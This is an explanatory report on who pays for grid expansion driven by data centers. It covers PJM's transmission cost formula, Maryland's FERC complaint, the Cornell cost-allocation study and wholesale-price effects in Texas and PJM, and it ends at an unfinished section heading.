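PJM's region has 21 zones, which mostly follow utility territories. For a line of 500 kilovolts or more, each zone pays:

share of cost = ½ × (zone's share of peak demand) + ½ × (zone's share of the line's modeled use)

The first half of the formula treats a large line as a benefit to the whole network. For the second half, PJM simulates sending power from all the region's plants to each zone in turn and measures how much flows over the new line. PJM also uses the formula for some pairs of 345-kilovolt lines and for smaller equipment that supports the large lines.

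Suppose a developer builds a $1 billion line to serve data centers in one zone. That zone has 15% of the region's peak demand and 50% of the line's modeled use, so it pays 32.5% of the cost, or $325 million. A neighboring zone with no new data centers has 6% of peak demand and 15% of modeled use, and it pays $105 million. A distant zone that also has 6% of peak demand but doesn't use the line pays $30 million.

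The formula doesn't account for why PJM ordered the line. Even if the old lines were good enough for its customers, the neighboring zone pays more than the distant one because some of its own power would flow over the new line. About $1.3 billion of Maryland's $2.0 billion cost is based on its modeled use of the lines, and the rest on its share of peak demand.

When PJM orders a lower-voltage line to keep the regional grid reliable, it divides the entire cost according to modeled use. When a utility builds a local line to connect one data center, only customers in that utility's area pay. A household in Baltimore therefore pays nothing to connect a data center in Loudoun County, but it helps pay for the 500-kilovolt lines that bring power to the area.

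PJM's earlier method of charging for large lines was closer to what Maryland wants. When a line exceeded its limit, the zones whose customers were using it at the time paid for the upgrade. In its answer to the complaint, PJM Interconnection (2026) explains that FERC found this method unreasonable in 2012. Many customers can bring a line close to its limit, but only those who pushed it over had to pay. A large new line also relieves problems in other places, and its users change over the 40 years or more that it operates. FERC approved the present formula in 2013, before a single customer could need as much power as a city.

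### Valley Link, from approval to a household's bill

Valley Link was part of the 2024 round. In May 2025 FERC allowed three Valley Link companies to start charging customers for the project during construction, years before it carries any power. FERC also rejected a proposed rate covering $3 billion of the work, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Federal agency rejects rate proposal covering $3 billion of transmission projects*. In November 2026, Phillips writes, the office reported that the developers had raised their cost estimate by more than $2 billion, or 73%, and delayed the opening by two years.

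The owners of such a line calculate the amount they may collect each year much as a utility does in a rate case, but under terms that FERC approves. PJM divides that amount among the zones, and the utilities and retailers in each zone pass it on to customers. State regulators influence how a zone's share is split between households and businesses, but they can't refuse the charge. In Maryland, the charge appears in the supply part of the bill.

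Maryland's share of the whole 2024 round is about 10%. If its share of Valley Link is the same, the state is responsible for about $300 million of the original $3 billion. Based on the office's figures for that round, annual charges would be roughly 10% of construction cost, or $31 million. Households pay about half of Maryland's total, which comes to $6.60 a year, or 55 cents a month, for each of some 2.4 million household customers. The 73% increase would raise the monthly amount to about 95 cents. Maryland's actual share of Valley Link could be higher or lower, since PJM calculates modeled use separately for each line.

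### Maryland's complaint

In May 2026 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel asked FERC to overturn PJM's formula for assigning the cost of lines that serve data centers. The office estimates that the three rounds will cost the average Maryland household $345 over ten years. Its *OPC complaint challenges PJM cost rules for unfairly assigning $2 billion* puts the totals at $823 million for residential customers, $146 million for commercial and $629 million for industrial.

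The average household would pay $34.50 a year. That is just under $3 a month, or about 2% of a $156 monthly bill, and much less than the recent increase in capacity charges. The amount varies by utility. WBOC's *AI data centers in other states could drive up electric bills* reports estimates of $205 over ten years for the average Delmarva Power household and $508 for Choptank Electric Cooperative members.

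These averages are lower than what households will pay in later years. The office expects the charges to begin in 2029 and peak in 2033. The latest round is by far the most expensive to build but has the smallest ten-year charge in the table, probably because most of its lines will open late in the period. If Maryland paid 10% of each line's construction cost every year, the average household would pay about $43 a year once all the lines were running. Customers will keep paying long after the ten years end.

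The new lines add to a part of the bill that was already growing. Transmission makes up about 15% of a Maryland household's bill, and transmission rates at BGE, Pepco and Delmarva have risen five- to sixfold since 2010, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Maryland agencies ask federal regulators to reduce transmission profits*. Much of that increase came before the AI boom. A consultant's study for the office projects that Maryland could have to pay for another $5.4 billion of lines built between 2031 and 2035, compared with $7.1 billion over the past 20 years.

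The Maryland Office of People's Counsel mainly argues that Maryland did not create the need for the lines. In an earlier filing, it noted that PJM expected BGE's peak demand to be lower in 2030 than in 2024 and Pepco's to be only 5 megawatts higher. The office also objects that modeled use reflects only some of a line's benefits. PJM's calculation can show who benefits when a line prevents overloads or steady voltage problems, but not who benefits when it protects the grid from sudden disturbances, which large data centers can cause.

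The data centers might also never open. Maryland would then still owe its part of the cost, and its share could rise because Virginia would have less demand than PJM expected.

The office wants FERC to order PJM to study the three rounds again, work out how much of the need came from data centers, and charge that part to the zones where the data centers are. Maryland would get credits for what it pays after a refund date set by FERC. In the longer term, the office wants data centers to pay upfront the full cost of the network upgrades they cause, and to receive credits where appropriate. FERC already has similar rules for new power plants.

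Moving the cost to other zones would help Maryland households but could hurt those in Virginia, Ohio, Illinois and Pennsylvania. Dominion's customers, for example, would take on part of what Maryland now owes, and Dominion's households would pay some of that unless Virginia's regulators assigned it to the data centers. Only the longer-term proposal would charge data centers directly.

### How much of the $1.6 billion is due to data centers

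The $1.6 billion is the total that Maryland customers would pay for the three rounds over the ten years, including any costs not caused by data centers. The office thinks data centers account for nearly all of it but wants PJM to study their share. PJM says it plans for changes in demand, power plants and markets together and doesn't assign individual lines to particular kinds of customers. It also says the complaint leaves out other reasons for new lines, particularly the closure of power plants.

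Maryland has lost 6,000 megawatts of generating capacity to plant closures since 2018 and added only 1,600, and it gets about 40% of its electricity from other states, Borgula reports for Capital News Service. The Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project, a disputed $424 million power line, would let the state import more. Maryland would therefore likely get some benefit from the line, even if demand in Virginia made it more urgent.

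Maryland's overall share isn't unusually large either. The state has roughly 9% of the people in PJM's region and would pay 9% of the $22.3 billion across the three rounds. Eighty state lawmakers who support the complaint say the formula hurts Maryland disproportionately because the state is next to Northern Virginia, Utility Dive reports. That may be true of particular lines, and Maryland's share of the 2022 round was higher, at 12%. The office's stronger argument is that Maryland's demand is barely growing, so its customers should pay little for lines that serve growth elsewhere.

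The estimates can also change a lot. The office earlier calculated that Maryland would pay nearly $800 million of a 2024 plan costing about $6 billion. The complaint's figure for that round is $533 million, based on more recent PJM data and a somewhat different way of counting the projects. However, the complaint leaves out the local projects that utilities build to connect data centers.

### The replies from PJM and the utilities

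In its July 2026 answer to the complaint, PJM says the formula already responds to data centers because PJM updates the shares every year. As more power flows to a zone with new data centers, that zone pays more. This is correct, but the adjustment is partial. In the example of the $1 billion line, if the host zone's share of peak demand rose from 15% to 20% and its share of modeled use from 50% to 60%, it would pay $400 million instead of $325 million. Other zones would still pay $600 million.

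PJM also argues that it is the wrong party to sue, since only the companies that own the lines can propose changes to the formula. It asked FERC to dismiss that part of the complaint against it but urged a prompt ruling, because an unresolved dispute could delay lines the grid needs.

Utilities say that lines used by everyone make the grid more reliable. Jeremy Slayton, a Dominion spokesman, told NPR that the company's lines are "core to the reliable electric service" it provides and that Virginia's State Corporation Commission reviews and approves what customers pay. Lucy Qiu of the University of Maryland told NPR there is evidence that people near data centers have fewer outages, because the data centers need sturdier local equipment. She also said that some of the lines and substations would have needed replacing anyway.

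Regulators sometimes limit costs. Besides rejecting the Valley Link rate, FERC ruled that a company building five large lines in Ohio had not justified its requested profit, according to *Federal regulators side with OPC*, from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel. Maryland customers will pay for part of those lines. But lowering a line's cost doesn't change which states pay for it, and Virginia's commission has no duty to protect Maryland households.

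FERC appears not to have ruled on the complaint as of late November 2026. In June it ordered PJM to justify its rules for large customers and to show that states get enough information to divide data-center costs as they see fit. Consumer advocates from five states said the order fails to address who pays for network upgrades (Howland 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). Better information would help Virginia divide its share between data centers and households, but it wouldn't help Maryland much, because a state has no power to send PJM's charges back across its border (Maryland Office of People's Counsel, *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify 'show cause' order*).

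### The estimate of $168 to $216 a year

The Tom's Guide article also gives a much larger figure for Maryland, $168 to $216 a year per household. NPR says the increase is primarily due to data centers, but it attributes the figure to "one estimate" without naming the source or the charges included.

The two amounts equal exactly $14 and $18 a month, so they probably began as monthly estimates. They are too large to be the cost of the new regional lines, which would add about $3 a month. They are much closer to the $15 a month that data centers would have added to capacity charges in 2025/26 for the example household with 3 kilowatts of peak demand. Capacity charges are therefore likely to make up most or all of the estimate, though it could include other charges. The range is weak evidence for what Maryland households pay because it comes without a method, and it would be a mistake to add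 the $34.50 for transmission to it.

### Lines that connect a single data center

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has counted the local projects that the Maryland complaint leaves out. Mike Jacobs looked through utilities' brief descriptions of their planned transmission projects for the group, identified those meant to connect data centers, and traced their costs into PJM's regional plan. The group's *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs* (2025) puts the total at $4.3 billion for projects approved in 2024 in Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Virginia and West Virginia. In a later post, the group added $3 billion for 2025.

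These projects connect a data center to the existing grid and often include transformers on the data center's property. Many cost $25 million to $100 million each. Utilities usually add the cost to the transmission charges that all their customers pay, under rules written before a single customer could need so much equipment. Jacobs calls this a "regulatory gap" and wants regulators to assign the cost instead to the data center or to a separate group of similar customers.

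The $4.3 billion is a construction cost. Energy Central's *PJM customers paid $4.4B last year for data center transmission upgrade* wrongly presents the construction cost as what customers paid in 2024. At the same rough rate of 10% a year, customers would pay about $430 million annually for the 2024 projects. Projects in Virginia make up nearly half the cost of those Jacobs found for 2022 to 2024. If the 2024 projects follow the same pattern, Virginia's share would be a little under $25 per resident per year, including what businesses and data centers pay.

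The count shows who is responsible for the initial cost more clearly than the Maryland complaint does, because a line to a single data center has an obvious cause. But it doesn't measure how much other customers eventually lose. Data centers pay monthly transmission charges, and over many years a large one might pay more than the cost of its connection. If it closes early or uses less power than planned, other customers have to make up the difference.

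### Household bills in Virginia

Virginia's households pay for both regional lines and local connections. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, forecast that growing demand could raise a typical Dominion household's generation and transmission costs by $14 to $37 a month by 2040, before inflation. The commission found that Dominion's rates at the time divided costs fairly between data centers and other customers, but it was concerned that the utility would need so many new plants and lines that everyone's costs would rise.

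It is too early to test a forecast for 2040. From 2019 to 2025, Virginia's rates rose less than Maryland's, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Dominion's customers are less exposed to PJM's capacity prices because the company owns most of the power plants that serve them.

In November 2025, however, the State Corporation Commission approved a Dominion rate increase that adds about $11 a month in 2026 for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours, and about $2 more in 2027. The increase covers many kinds of costs, so it can't be attributed to data centers alone. In the same decision, the commission created a separate rate class for the largest customers.

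## The Cornell study of who was billed for new grid spending

The disputes in Maryland and Virginia concern parts of one regional grid. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University compared the costs that customers cause with what they pay in four regional grids. Their study, published in *Nature Energy* on November 9, 2026, covers 2020 to 2025 and uses data on about 4,000 existing and proposed data centers.

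Spending on the four grids rose from $2 billion in 2020 to $34.2 billion in 2025, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers*. Feng and You attribute $8.25 billion of the 2025 total to data centers. Kantra reports in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs* that data centers paid $3.12 billion, or 38% of that amount. Households caused just under $3.5 billion of the spending but were billed more than $16 billion.

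In the table, the row for other customers and causes is what remains, assuming the amounts billed add up to total spending.

| Group | Spending it caused | Amount billed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | $8.25 billion | $3.12 billion | −$5.1 billion |
| Households | $3.5 billion | $16 billion | +$12.5 billion |
| Other customers and causes | $22.5 billion | $15.1 billion | −$7.4 billion |
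| Total | $34.2 billion | $34.2 billion | 0 |

Kantra describes the four grids by places they serve, including Northern Virginia, the Dallas–Fort Worth area, the Midwest and the southern San Francisco Bay Area. The grids are therefore probably PJM, ERCOT in Texas, MISO in the Midwest and CAISO in California. The study also has results on wholesale prices in New York and New England, which have their own grid operators, so its wholesale price analysis seems to cover more of the country than those four grids.

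Researchers can fairly easily check what the cost-allocation rules charge each group, but deciding who caused a project takes more judgment. The press accounts give Feng and You's totals without explaining how they decided this. Researchers can go by the stated purpose of each project, as Mike Jacobs did for the Union of Concerned Scientists. They can also divide spending according to growth in demand, or model the grid with and without data centers. Suppose a region would have needed a new line in 2032, but data centers make it necessary in 2026. Researchers who go by stated purpose would assign data centers the whole cost, while those who model the grid might assign them only the cost of building the line six years early.

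The study's attribution doesn't look extreme. Feng and You attributed 24% of the 2025 spending to data centers. Data centers make up about 55% of the growth in peak demand expected nationally over the next five years, according to *Load Growth Is Only One Piece of the Electricity Price Puzzle*, T&D World's summary of the Columbia review by Rivera Rivota and colleagues. If Feng and You had divided all the spending in proportion to expected growth, they would probably have assigned data centers much more than $8.25 billion. The $8.25 billion is also plausible next to the $4.3 billion that the Union of Concerned Scientists found for connections alone in seven PJM states in 2024.

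### Dividing costs by past use

Feng and You mainly blame rules that divide the cost of new equipment according to customers' past electricity use, because a data center that hasn't opened has used none. In You's words, this is "a chicken-and-egg problem", because a data center can't run until someone has expanded the grid to supply it.

Suppose a region spends $1 billion on new lines, $600 million of it for data centers that are still under construction. In the previous year, households used 40% of the region's electricity, existing data centers used 5%, and other businesses used the rest. If the region splits the cost according to that year's use, data centers pay $50 million and households pay $400 million.

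However, customers pay for a line over several decades, and their shares can change. If data centers grow to 20% of the region's electricity use and the region updates its shares, data centers' share of the same $1 billion would be $200 million and households' share would be about $340 million. Data centers would still pay only a third of the costs they caused. A comparison made in 2025, when many of the data centers had not yet opened, probably shows the imbalance near its largest. The gap should narrow if the data centers open and run for many years, but it won't if developers cancel the projects.

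An article from the University of Florida suggests another reason that households may pay too much. Data centers' representatives can argue in rate cases for a small share of the costs, while average households may have nobody to examine or answer those arguments. This varies by state. Maryland has a public office that represents households, as its complaint about PJM's power lines shows, but the office can't change the federal rules on its own.

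### What explains the rest of households' excess

Households paid about $12.5 billion more than the new grid spending they caused, and data centers paid about $5.1 billion less than they caused. Even if households covered the data centers' entire shortfall, it would make up only 41% of what households overpaid.

The real proportion is probably lower, because offices, shops and factories also cover part of the shortfall. Bot Mutiny's *Data Centers Paid 38% of the Grid Costs Tied to Their Growth* (2026), a blog post based on Cornell's announcement and the CBS report, says the $5.1 billion fell largely on residents. Kantra says more cautiously that other customers covered it and that households bore a substantial share. Households paid a little over half of everything that data centers didn't pay. If they covered the same proportion of the shortfall, it cost them about $2.6 billion, or 21% of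 their excess.

Most of the excess therefore depends on the $22.5 billion of spending that neither households nor data centers caused. Some of that spending may serve growing factories and other businesses. T&D World reports that manufacturing and other industry account for about a quarter of expected growth in peak demand. If businesses caused all $22.5 billion, they paid $7.4 billion less than they should have, and households subsidized them more than they subsidized data centers.

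But much of the $22.5 billion may not be attributable to any single group of customers. About 70% of the country's transmission lines are at least 25 years old, and 60% of circuit breakers are more than 30 years old. The Columbia review also lists grid hardening (strengthening equipment against storms and fires) among the main pressures on prices. Households whose electricity use hasn't grown still need old lines replaced, and almost any rule for dividing the cost would charge them a share.

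If all $22.5 billion was for work of this kind and households owed half, their share would be about $11.2 billion. With the $3.5 billion for their own growth, they would owe $14.7 billion in total. Their actual bill of $16 billion would then be only $1.3 billion too high.

The most striking comparison, $3.5 billion with $16 billion, is therefore weak evidence of what data centers cost households. The gap between $8.25 billion and $3.12 billion is much better evidence. Households' 47% share of the total bill isn't unusual in itself. In Maryland, for example, they pay about half of the charges for PJM's new regional lines.

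### From grid spending to a monthly bill

The $34.2 billion is probably the cost of building new equipment, which customers will pay for over decades. Bot Mutiny says Cornell describes it as transmission investment. If so, "billed" means that the rules assign a cost to a group, and households did not pay $16 billion in 2025.

The total also can't include all grid investment, because it grew 17-fold in five years, while T&D World reports that investment in transmission and distribution rose by 50% between 2019 and 2023. Feng and You may have counted mainly new regional projects, which operators approve in irregular batches; PJM's last three ranged from $5.1 billion to $11.8 billion. If so, the increase since 2020 partly reflects when operators approved projects.

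PJM serves 67 million people in roughly 27 million households. If those households alone had to cover the full $5.1 billion, each would owe $190. At about 10% of construction cost a year, each would pay $19 a year, or $1.60 a month, which is a rough upper limit on the effect on bills. Businesses pay part of the cost, and the other three grids also serve tens of millions of people, so the average would be well under $1 a month. Another year with the same shortfall would add about as much again. If the $34.2 billion were a single year's charges, the yearly and monthly amounts would be ten times larger.

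### Earlier studies that found no subsidy

The Cornell study is less than a month old, and most of the published research that disagrees with it came earlier. In *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, a report by the consulting firm E3, Beer, Chan and Patel (2026) found "no quantitative evidence to date" that other customers have historically subsidized data centers. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and large technology companies, commissioned the report, according to Axios' *Data center industry ramps up pushback on cost claims* (2026). Feng and You have since offered the kind of quantitative evidence that E3 did not find.

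EPRI (2026) also found no evidence that costs had shifted onto households. It compared states' retail prices in 2015 and 2024 and found that the cost of supplying each kilowatt-hour falls as demand grows. Its data end before 2025, the year of Cornell's main results.

EPRI and Cornell can both be right, because a data center also pays toward equipment that was there before it arrived. Suppose a utility's existing lines cost customers $400 million a year. A data center opens, needs new lines costing $30 million a year, and accounts for 10% of the utility's sales. If the utility splits all its line costs among customers according to how much electricity they use, the data center pays 10% of $430 million, or $43 million. Other customers pay $27 million a year for new lines that only the data center needed. Yet their total falls from $400 million to $387 million, because the data center also pays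 $40 million a year toward the old lines.

Other customers would benefit only if the new lines cost less than about $44 million a year. According to press accounts, the Cornell comparison covers only new spending, so it can show that data centers underpay for new equipment but not whether households would have lower bills without data centers.

Bot Mutiny contrasts the study with University of Southern California research that links a doubling of a utility's data-center capacity to an increase of less than $1 a month in a typical household bill. That sounds much smaller than the $16 billion total, but it is in line with the monthly estimate above.

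### Rural and low-income households

The most misleading number in the coverage is 76%. CBS News reports that some rural and lower-income residents faced energy cost increases 76% larger than those of urban residents. La Opinión's *Estudio revela quiénes pagan más por la electricidad* (2026) describes an economic impact up to 76% greater, and the headline of Infobae's *Los centros de datos de IA castigan con facturas* (2026) changes the larger increase to bills up to 76% higher.

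Kantra instead reports that the share of rural households spending more than 6% of their income on energy grew 76% more than the corresponding urban share. This version is probably correct, because a reporter could easily simplify it into a difference in costs but would be unlikely to invent the 6% threshold.

Suppose the share of urban households above the threshold rises from 20% to 25%, while the rural share rises from 25% to 33.8%. The rural increase of 8.8 percentage points is 76% larger than the urban increase of 5 points. This can happen without any household's bill rising by close to 76%. A household with an income of $40,000 reaches the threshold when it spends $200 a month on energy, so an increase from $198 to $202 would put it above the threshold.

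More rural households may already be close to the threshold, so more of them could cross it even if everyone's bill rose by the same few dollars. The finding still suggests that the burden is growing faster where budgets are tighter. But fuel prices and storms also raise energy costs, and it isn't clear from the press accounts how much of the 76% difference is due to data centers.

Feng and You also found a "paradoxical mismatch" between costs and AI use. West Virginia and Ohio were among the states with the largest cost increases linked to data centers, but their residents reported some of the lowest use of generative AI. The mismatch raises a reasonable point about fairness, though AI accounts for only a minority of data centers' electricity today. Ohio also has many data centers of its own, so its households aren't paying only for Virginia's.

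The study also counts some economic benefits. Kantra reports an estimate of about 15,000 jobs for every gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of data centers, of which about 2,700 would be directly tied to the centers. Each dollar of state incentives produced $180 in workers' income in California but only $2 in Virginia. These benefits don't lower the bills of households in New Jersey or Pennsylvania that help pay for Virginia's grid.

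### Reducing use for 22 hours a year

Feng and You estimate that data centers could reduce the need for expensive grid upgrades by using less electricity during 22 hours of peak demand a year, or 0.25% of the year. So few hours can be enough because utilities build the grid for its highest load, which lasts only a few hours on the hottest or coldest days. A company with data centers in several regions could move some of its computing to another region during those hours.

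Christopher Knittel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimates that flexible data centers could save 2% to 7% of costs, according to MIT Sloan. How much a data center can reduce its load depends on the type of computing and how long the work can wait. Training an AI model may be easier to postpone than answering users' requests. Moving work to another region helps less when a heat wave covers both regions. Grid planners can leave out a new line only if they are sure the data center will reduce its load when asked. That probably requires a binding contract or equipment that lets the utility reduce the load remotely. The data center would still need a line connecting it to the grid.

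Households could even lose from this arrangement if regulators don't change how they divide costs. Many rules, including half of PJM's formula for large lines, base charges on use at peak demand. Suppose a region's grid costs $1 billion a year, and a data center that accounts for 10% of peak demand needs another $50 million a year of upgrades. Other customers pay 90% of $1.05 billion, or $945 million. If the data center instead shuts down during peak hours, the region avoids the upgrades, but the data center pays nothing and other customers pay the full $1 billion, which is $55 million more than if it had kept running. A minimum charge for large customers would prevent this.

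Feng and You also suggest that data centers pay states directly for the demand they add. This would be a simpler way to deal with the problem of past use, provided regulators used the money to lower other customers' charges.

### Wholesale prices near data centers

The study estimates that data centers raised wholesale prices in 2025 by almost 20% in the southern Bay Area, nearly 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth and 15% in Virginia. The increases were largest on grids that were already under strain, where extra demand is more likely to require an expensive plant. New York and New England, which have fewer data centers, showed no clear effect. Rates in New York, Massachusetts and Maine still rose by more than 2 cents per kilowatt-hour after inflation between 2019 and 2025, so other costs must explain most of the increase there.

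The California result may be consistent with a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper by Kay, Reaser and Taylor, which Bot Mutiny says found little effect in most of the state. Wholesale prices vary by location. When the lines into an area are full, it has to rely on more expensive plants nearby, and its price can rise while prices elsewhere in the state barely change.

A 15% increase in the wholesale price adds much less than 15% to a household's bill. PJM's energy price averaged about $49 per megawatt-hour in 2025. If data centers had raised it by 15% across the region, they would account for about $6.40 of that. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would then pay just under $6 more each month, if the full amount reached its bill.

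In some of the states with the largest cost increases, households may never pay part of the increase. Mountain State Spotlight (2025), a news site in West Virginia, reports that PJM's higher capacity costs don't affect the roughly 460,000 residents served by Appalachian Power and Wheeling Power, because the utilities' parent company owns enough power plants to supply them. The plants should also protect these residents from much of the increase in energy prices, but the residents would still pay for transmission lines.

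Wholesale prices may nonetheless matter more to households than the rules for dividing the cost of power lines. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled the data centers planned in Texas and attributed 68% of the resulting increase in household costs to wholesale prices and 32% to transmission. In their model, exempting data centers from sharing transmission costs would add another 0.23 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $2 a month for the household using 900 kilowatt-hours.

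## Wholesale prices in Texas and across the country

Texas has no capacity auction, so data centers there can't raise household bills through capacity prices, as they have in New Jersey and Maryland. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state, and power plants on that grid must earn nearly all their money by selling energy. Texas is therefore a good place to study the price of energy alone.

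### How the last plant needed sets the price

Power plants differ widely in what it costs them to produce one more megawatt-hour. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculate this cost for 3,368 generating units, nearly all of which burn coal, gas or oil:

cost per megawatt-hour = (fuel burned per megawatt-hour × price of fuel) + variable maintenance + pollution permits

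In 2025 the average was $31 for coal units, $47 for gas units and $356 for oil units. Gas units ranged from $14 to $558, partly because some burn much more gas than others for the same output. Wind, solar, nuclear and hydroelectric plants cost very little to run once built, so grid operators use them first. The last plant needed sets the price for all the plants in use, and it usually burns fuel.

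Suppose a region has 20,000 megawatts of wind, solar and nuclear power. It also has 30,000 megawatts of efficient gas plants that cost between $25 and $35 per megawatt-hour, 5,000 megawatts of older gas plants that cost between $35 and $100, and 1,000 megawatts of oil plants that cost $350. On a mild night customers need 35,000 megawatts, and the price is $30. Adding 2,000 megawatts of data centers raises it by 67 cents. On a hot evening customers need 54,000 megawatts, and the price is $87. Adding the same data centers then forces the operator to run the oil plants, which raises the price for everyone to $350.

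The average price increase over a year depends heavily on the number of hot evenings. If 50 hours a year are like the hot evening and the rest are like the mild night, the data centers raise the average price by about $2.17 per megawatt-hour. That is about $2 a month for a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours, and more than two thirds of that increase comes from those 50 hours.

In Texas, the price can also rise above what any plant costs to run. When reserves run low, ERCOT adds to the price, up to a cap of $5,000 per megawatt-hour. One hour at the cap raises the year's average price by 57 cents per megawatt-hour.

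### Tight and ample supply in Texas

In *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (March 2026), the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) modeled electricity demand growing faster than it expected. It raised its demand growth rates for 2026 and 2027 by half in regions with many new data centers and assumed that no extra power plants would open. In this scenario, the 2027 wholesale price rose by $37 per megawatt-hour in Texas, or 79%, but by only $2.60 in PJM, or 4%. If the full increase reached the bill, the household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $33 more a month in Texas and a little over $2 more in PJM.

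ERCOT has few connections to neighboring grids, so it can't import much power when its own plants can't meet demand. Prices in the model were especially high in late summer, when Texans use the most electricity and the wind is weakest. PJM can import power from its neighbors and has more coal and gas plants available.

The assumptions also added more demand in Texas than in PJM. EIA expected demand to grow by 10% a year in Texas and 3% a year in PJM. Raising both rates by half adds about 9% to Texas demand by 2027 but only 3% to PJM's. Gas was also 50 cents per million British thermal units more expensive everywhere in the model. An efficient gas plant burns about 7 million of these units per megawatt-hour, so the higher fuel price would add about $3.50 to the cost of each megawatt-hour, which could explain PJM's entire price increase.

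Wholesale prices in Texas stayed low and stable in the summer of 2026 despite record demand, according to a note from the energy think tank IEEFA (Wamsted and Feaster, 2026, *Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low*). Demand reached 91.1 gigawatts on July 22, more than 5.5 gigawatts above the previous official record (Nieboer, 2026, *Load at Play*). Weekly average peaks stayed above the 2023 record for six weeks (DiGangi, 2026, *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs*). EIA had earlier forecast that prices at ERCOT's northern trading hub would rise 45% in 2026, mainly because of summer spikes, the trade publication Facilities Dive reported.

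Wamsted and Feaster credit solar farms and batteries. Life:Powered's *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill* reports that the region has added more than 30 gigawatts of solar and 20 gigawatts of storage since 2021, but only 4 gigawatts of gas. Cheaper fuel probably helped too, since American power plants paid 9% less for gas in the second and third quarters of 2026, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. Nieboer thinks some large customers also used less power on the peak days to reduce their transmission charges, which Texas bases on demand at four summer peaks.

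Solar farms and batteries may do less to hold down prices in winter. During a storm in January 2026, wind and solar output averaged about 18% of full capacity, according to Life:Powered, a Texas advocacy group that favors coal, gas and nuclear plants.

### The Dallas Fed's estimate

To estimate how existing data centers affect prices, Kay and colleagues modeled every hour from January 2021 to September 2025 in 22 regions. They calculated which fossil-fuel plants would meet actual demand at the lowest cost, then repeated the calculation without the data centers' load. The estimated effect is the difference between the resulting prices. Since data centers don't publish their hourly power use, Kay and colleagues tried four assumptions about it, ranging from half of typical use to every data center running at full power all the time.

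Researchers have found that data centers raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average nationwide. By the third quarter of 2025, the increase was $0.50 to $2.00 per megawatt-hour, or about 45 cents to $1.80 a month for a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month. In the region that covers Virginia and the Carolinas, the increase was about $5 per megawatt-hour, or more than 10%, which adds about $4.50 a month for the same household.

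The increase in Texas was less than $1, even though Texas had more data centers than any region except Virginia and the Carolinas. Kay and colleagues think this is probably because Texas led the nation in building new supply. Over roughly the same period, from 2021 to 2024, residential rates in Texas's competitive market rose from 12.7 to 16.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Life:Powered. That increase adds $36 a month to the example household's bill, and data centers' effect on energy prices explains less than $1 of it. Cornell's estimate of nearly 17% for Dallas–Fort Worth is much higher, but it covers a smaller area.

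Extra power costs little in Texas. By one calculation, if only the cost of running power plants had determined where data centers were located, Texas would have had about 49% of the country's data-center computing in 2024 and 2025, instead of the actual 12%. Virginia and the Carolinas would have had less than 1%, instead of 39%.

### What the model holds fixed

The model changes only the output of fossil-fuel plants. It holds constant wind, solar, nuclear and hydroelectric output, plant outages, and the flow of power between regions. Without data centers, Virginia would probably import less power, but in the model its imports stay the same. Kay and colleagues say this makes the estimated local price effect too high in regions that import power and too low in regions that export it.

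The model also assumes that plant owners offer power at cost, and it leaves out the cost of starting a plant. It therefore doesn't reproduce the extra amounts that ERCOT adds to prices when reserves are low, and it may understate data centers' effect on prices when supply is tightest.

In states with wholesale markets, data centers raised total payments to fossil-fuel plants by $15.0 billion from 2021 to September 2025, assuming the centers ran mostly during business hours. Of this, $9.4 billion covered fuel and other running costs, and $5.6 billion was extra profit for the plants' owners. These sums exclude nuclear, wind and solar plants, which also receive the higher price, so the full transfer from customers to generators was probably larger. In states with vertically integrated utilities, regulators base rates on costs, and Kay and colleagues expect such gains to return to customers eventually.

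### Projections for 2028 and the conversion to household rates

In the model, wholesale prices rise about 50% by 2028 if every planned data center opens on schedule and runs at full power all the time. Kay and colleagues consider this scenario highly implausible. With 40% less new capacity than developers have announced and more typical use, the rise is about 20%. Both figures are relative to a future without data centers and assume that companies open and close power plants as already planned. If developers finish only half the planned solar farms and none of the planned wind farms, the cost of generation rises further.

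In an April 2026 revision, Kay and colleagues tested the assumption that a quarter of the new supply would not have been added without data centers. This barely changed the results until late 2028, when it implied that the main estimate was about 10% too high. Keeping coal plants open past their planned closing dates lowered 2028 prices significantly, mostly in the upper Midwest and upstate New York.

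The March version converts wholesale prices into retail ones by assuming that energy makes up half of the retail price and that the whole increase reaches customers within a year. A 20% wholesale increase then raises household rates by about 10%, or $16 on a $156 monthly bill, and a 50% increase adds $39. These amounts are probably too high. Facilities Dive reported that EIA put the average wholesale price for 2025 at $47 per megawatt-hour, or 4.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is little more than a quarter of the average residential rate. The half that Kay and colleagues use probably includes the cost of building and maintaining power plants. At $47, a 20% increase is $9.40 per megawatt-hour, which would add about $8.50 to the example household's monthly bill. A 50% increase would add about $21.

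Data centers can also lower rates by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. The April revision calculates when this would outweigh the higher price of energy, supposing that the data centers require no new fixed costs at all:

fixed costs' share of the bill ≥ (1 + d) ÷ (1 + d + η)

Suppose data centers increase electricity use by 5% and supply grows by 1% for each 1% rise in price. Other customers then benefit if fixed costs make up at least 51% of their bills. If supply is tight and grows by only 0.25% for each 1% rise in price, the threshold is 81%. Kay and colleagues estimate a threshold of 56% for the median region and above 80% for many others.

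The formula assumes that all customers pay the same rate. If data centers pay only the wholesale price, they contribute nothing to fixed costs.

### Bloomberg's 267%

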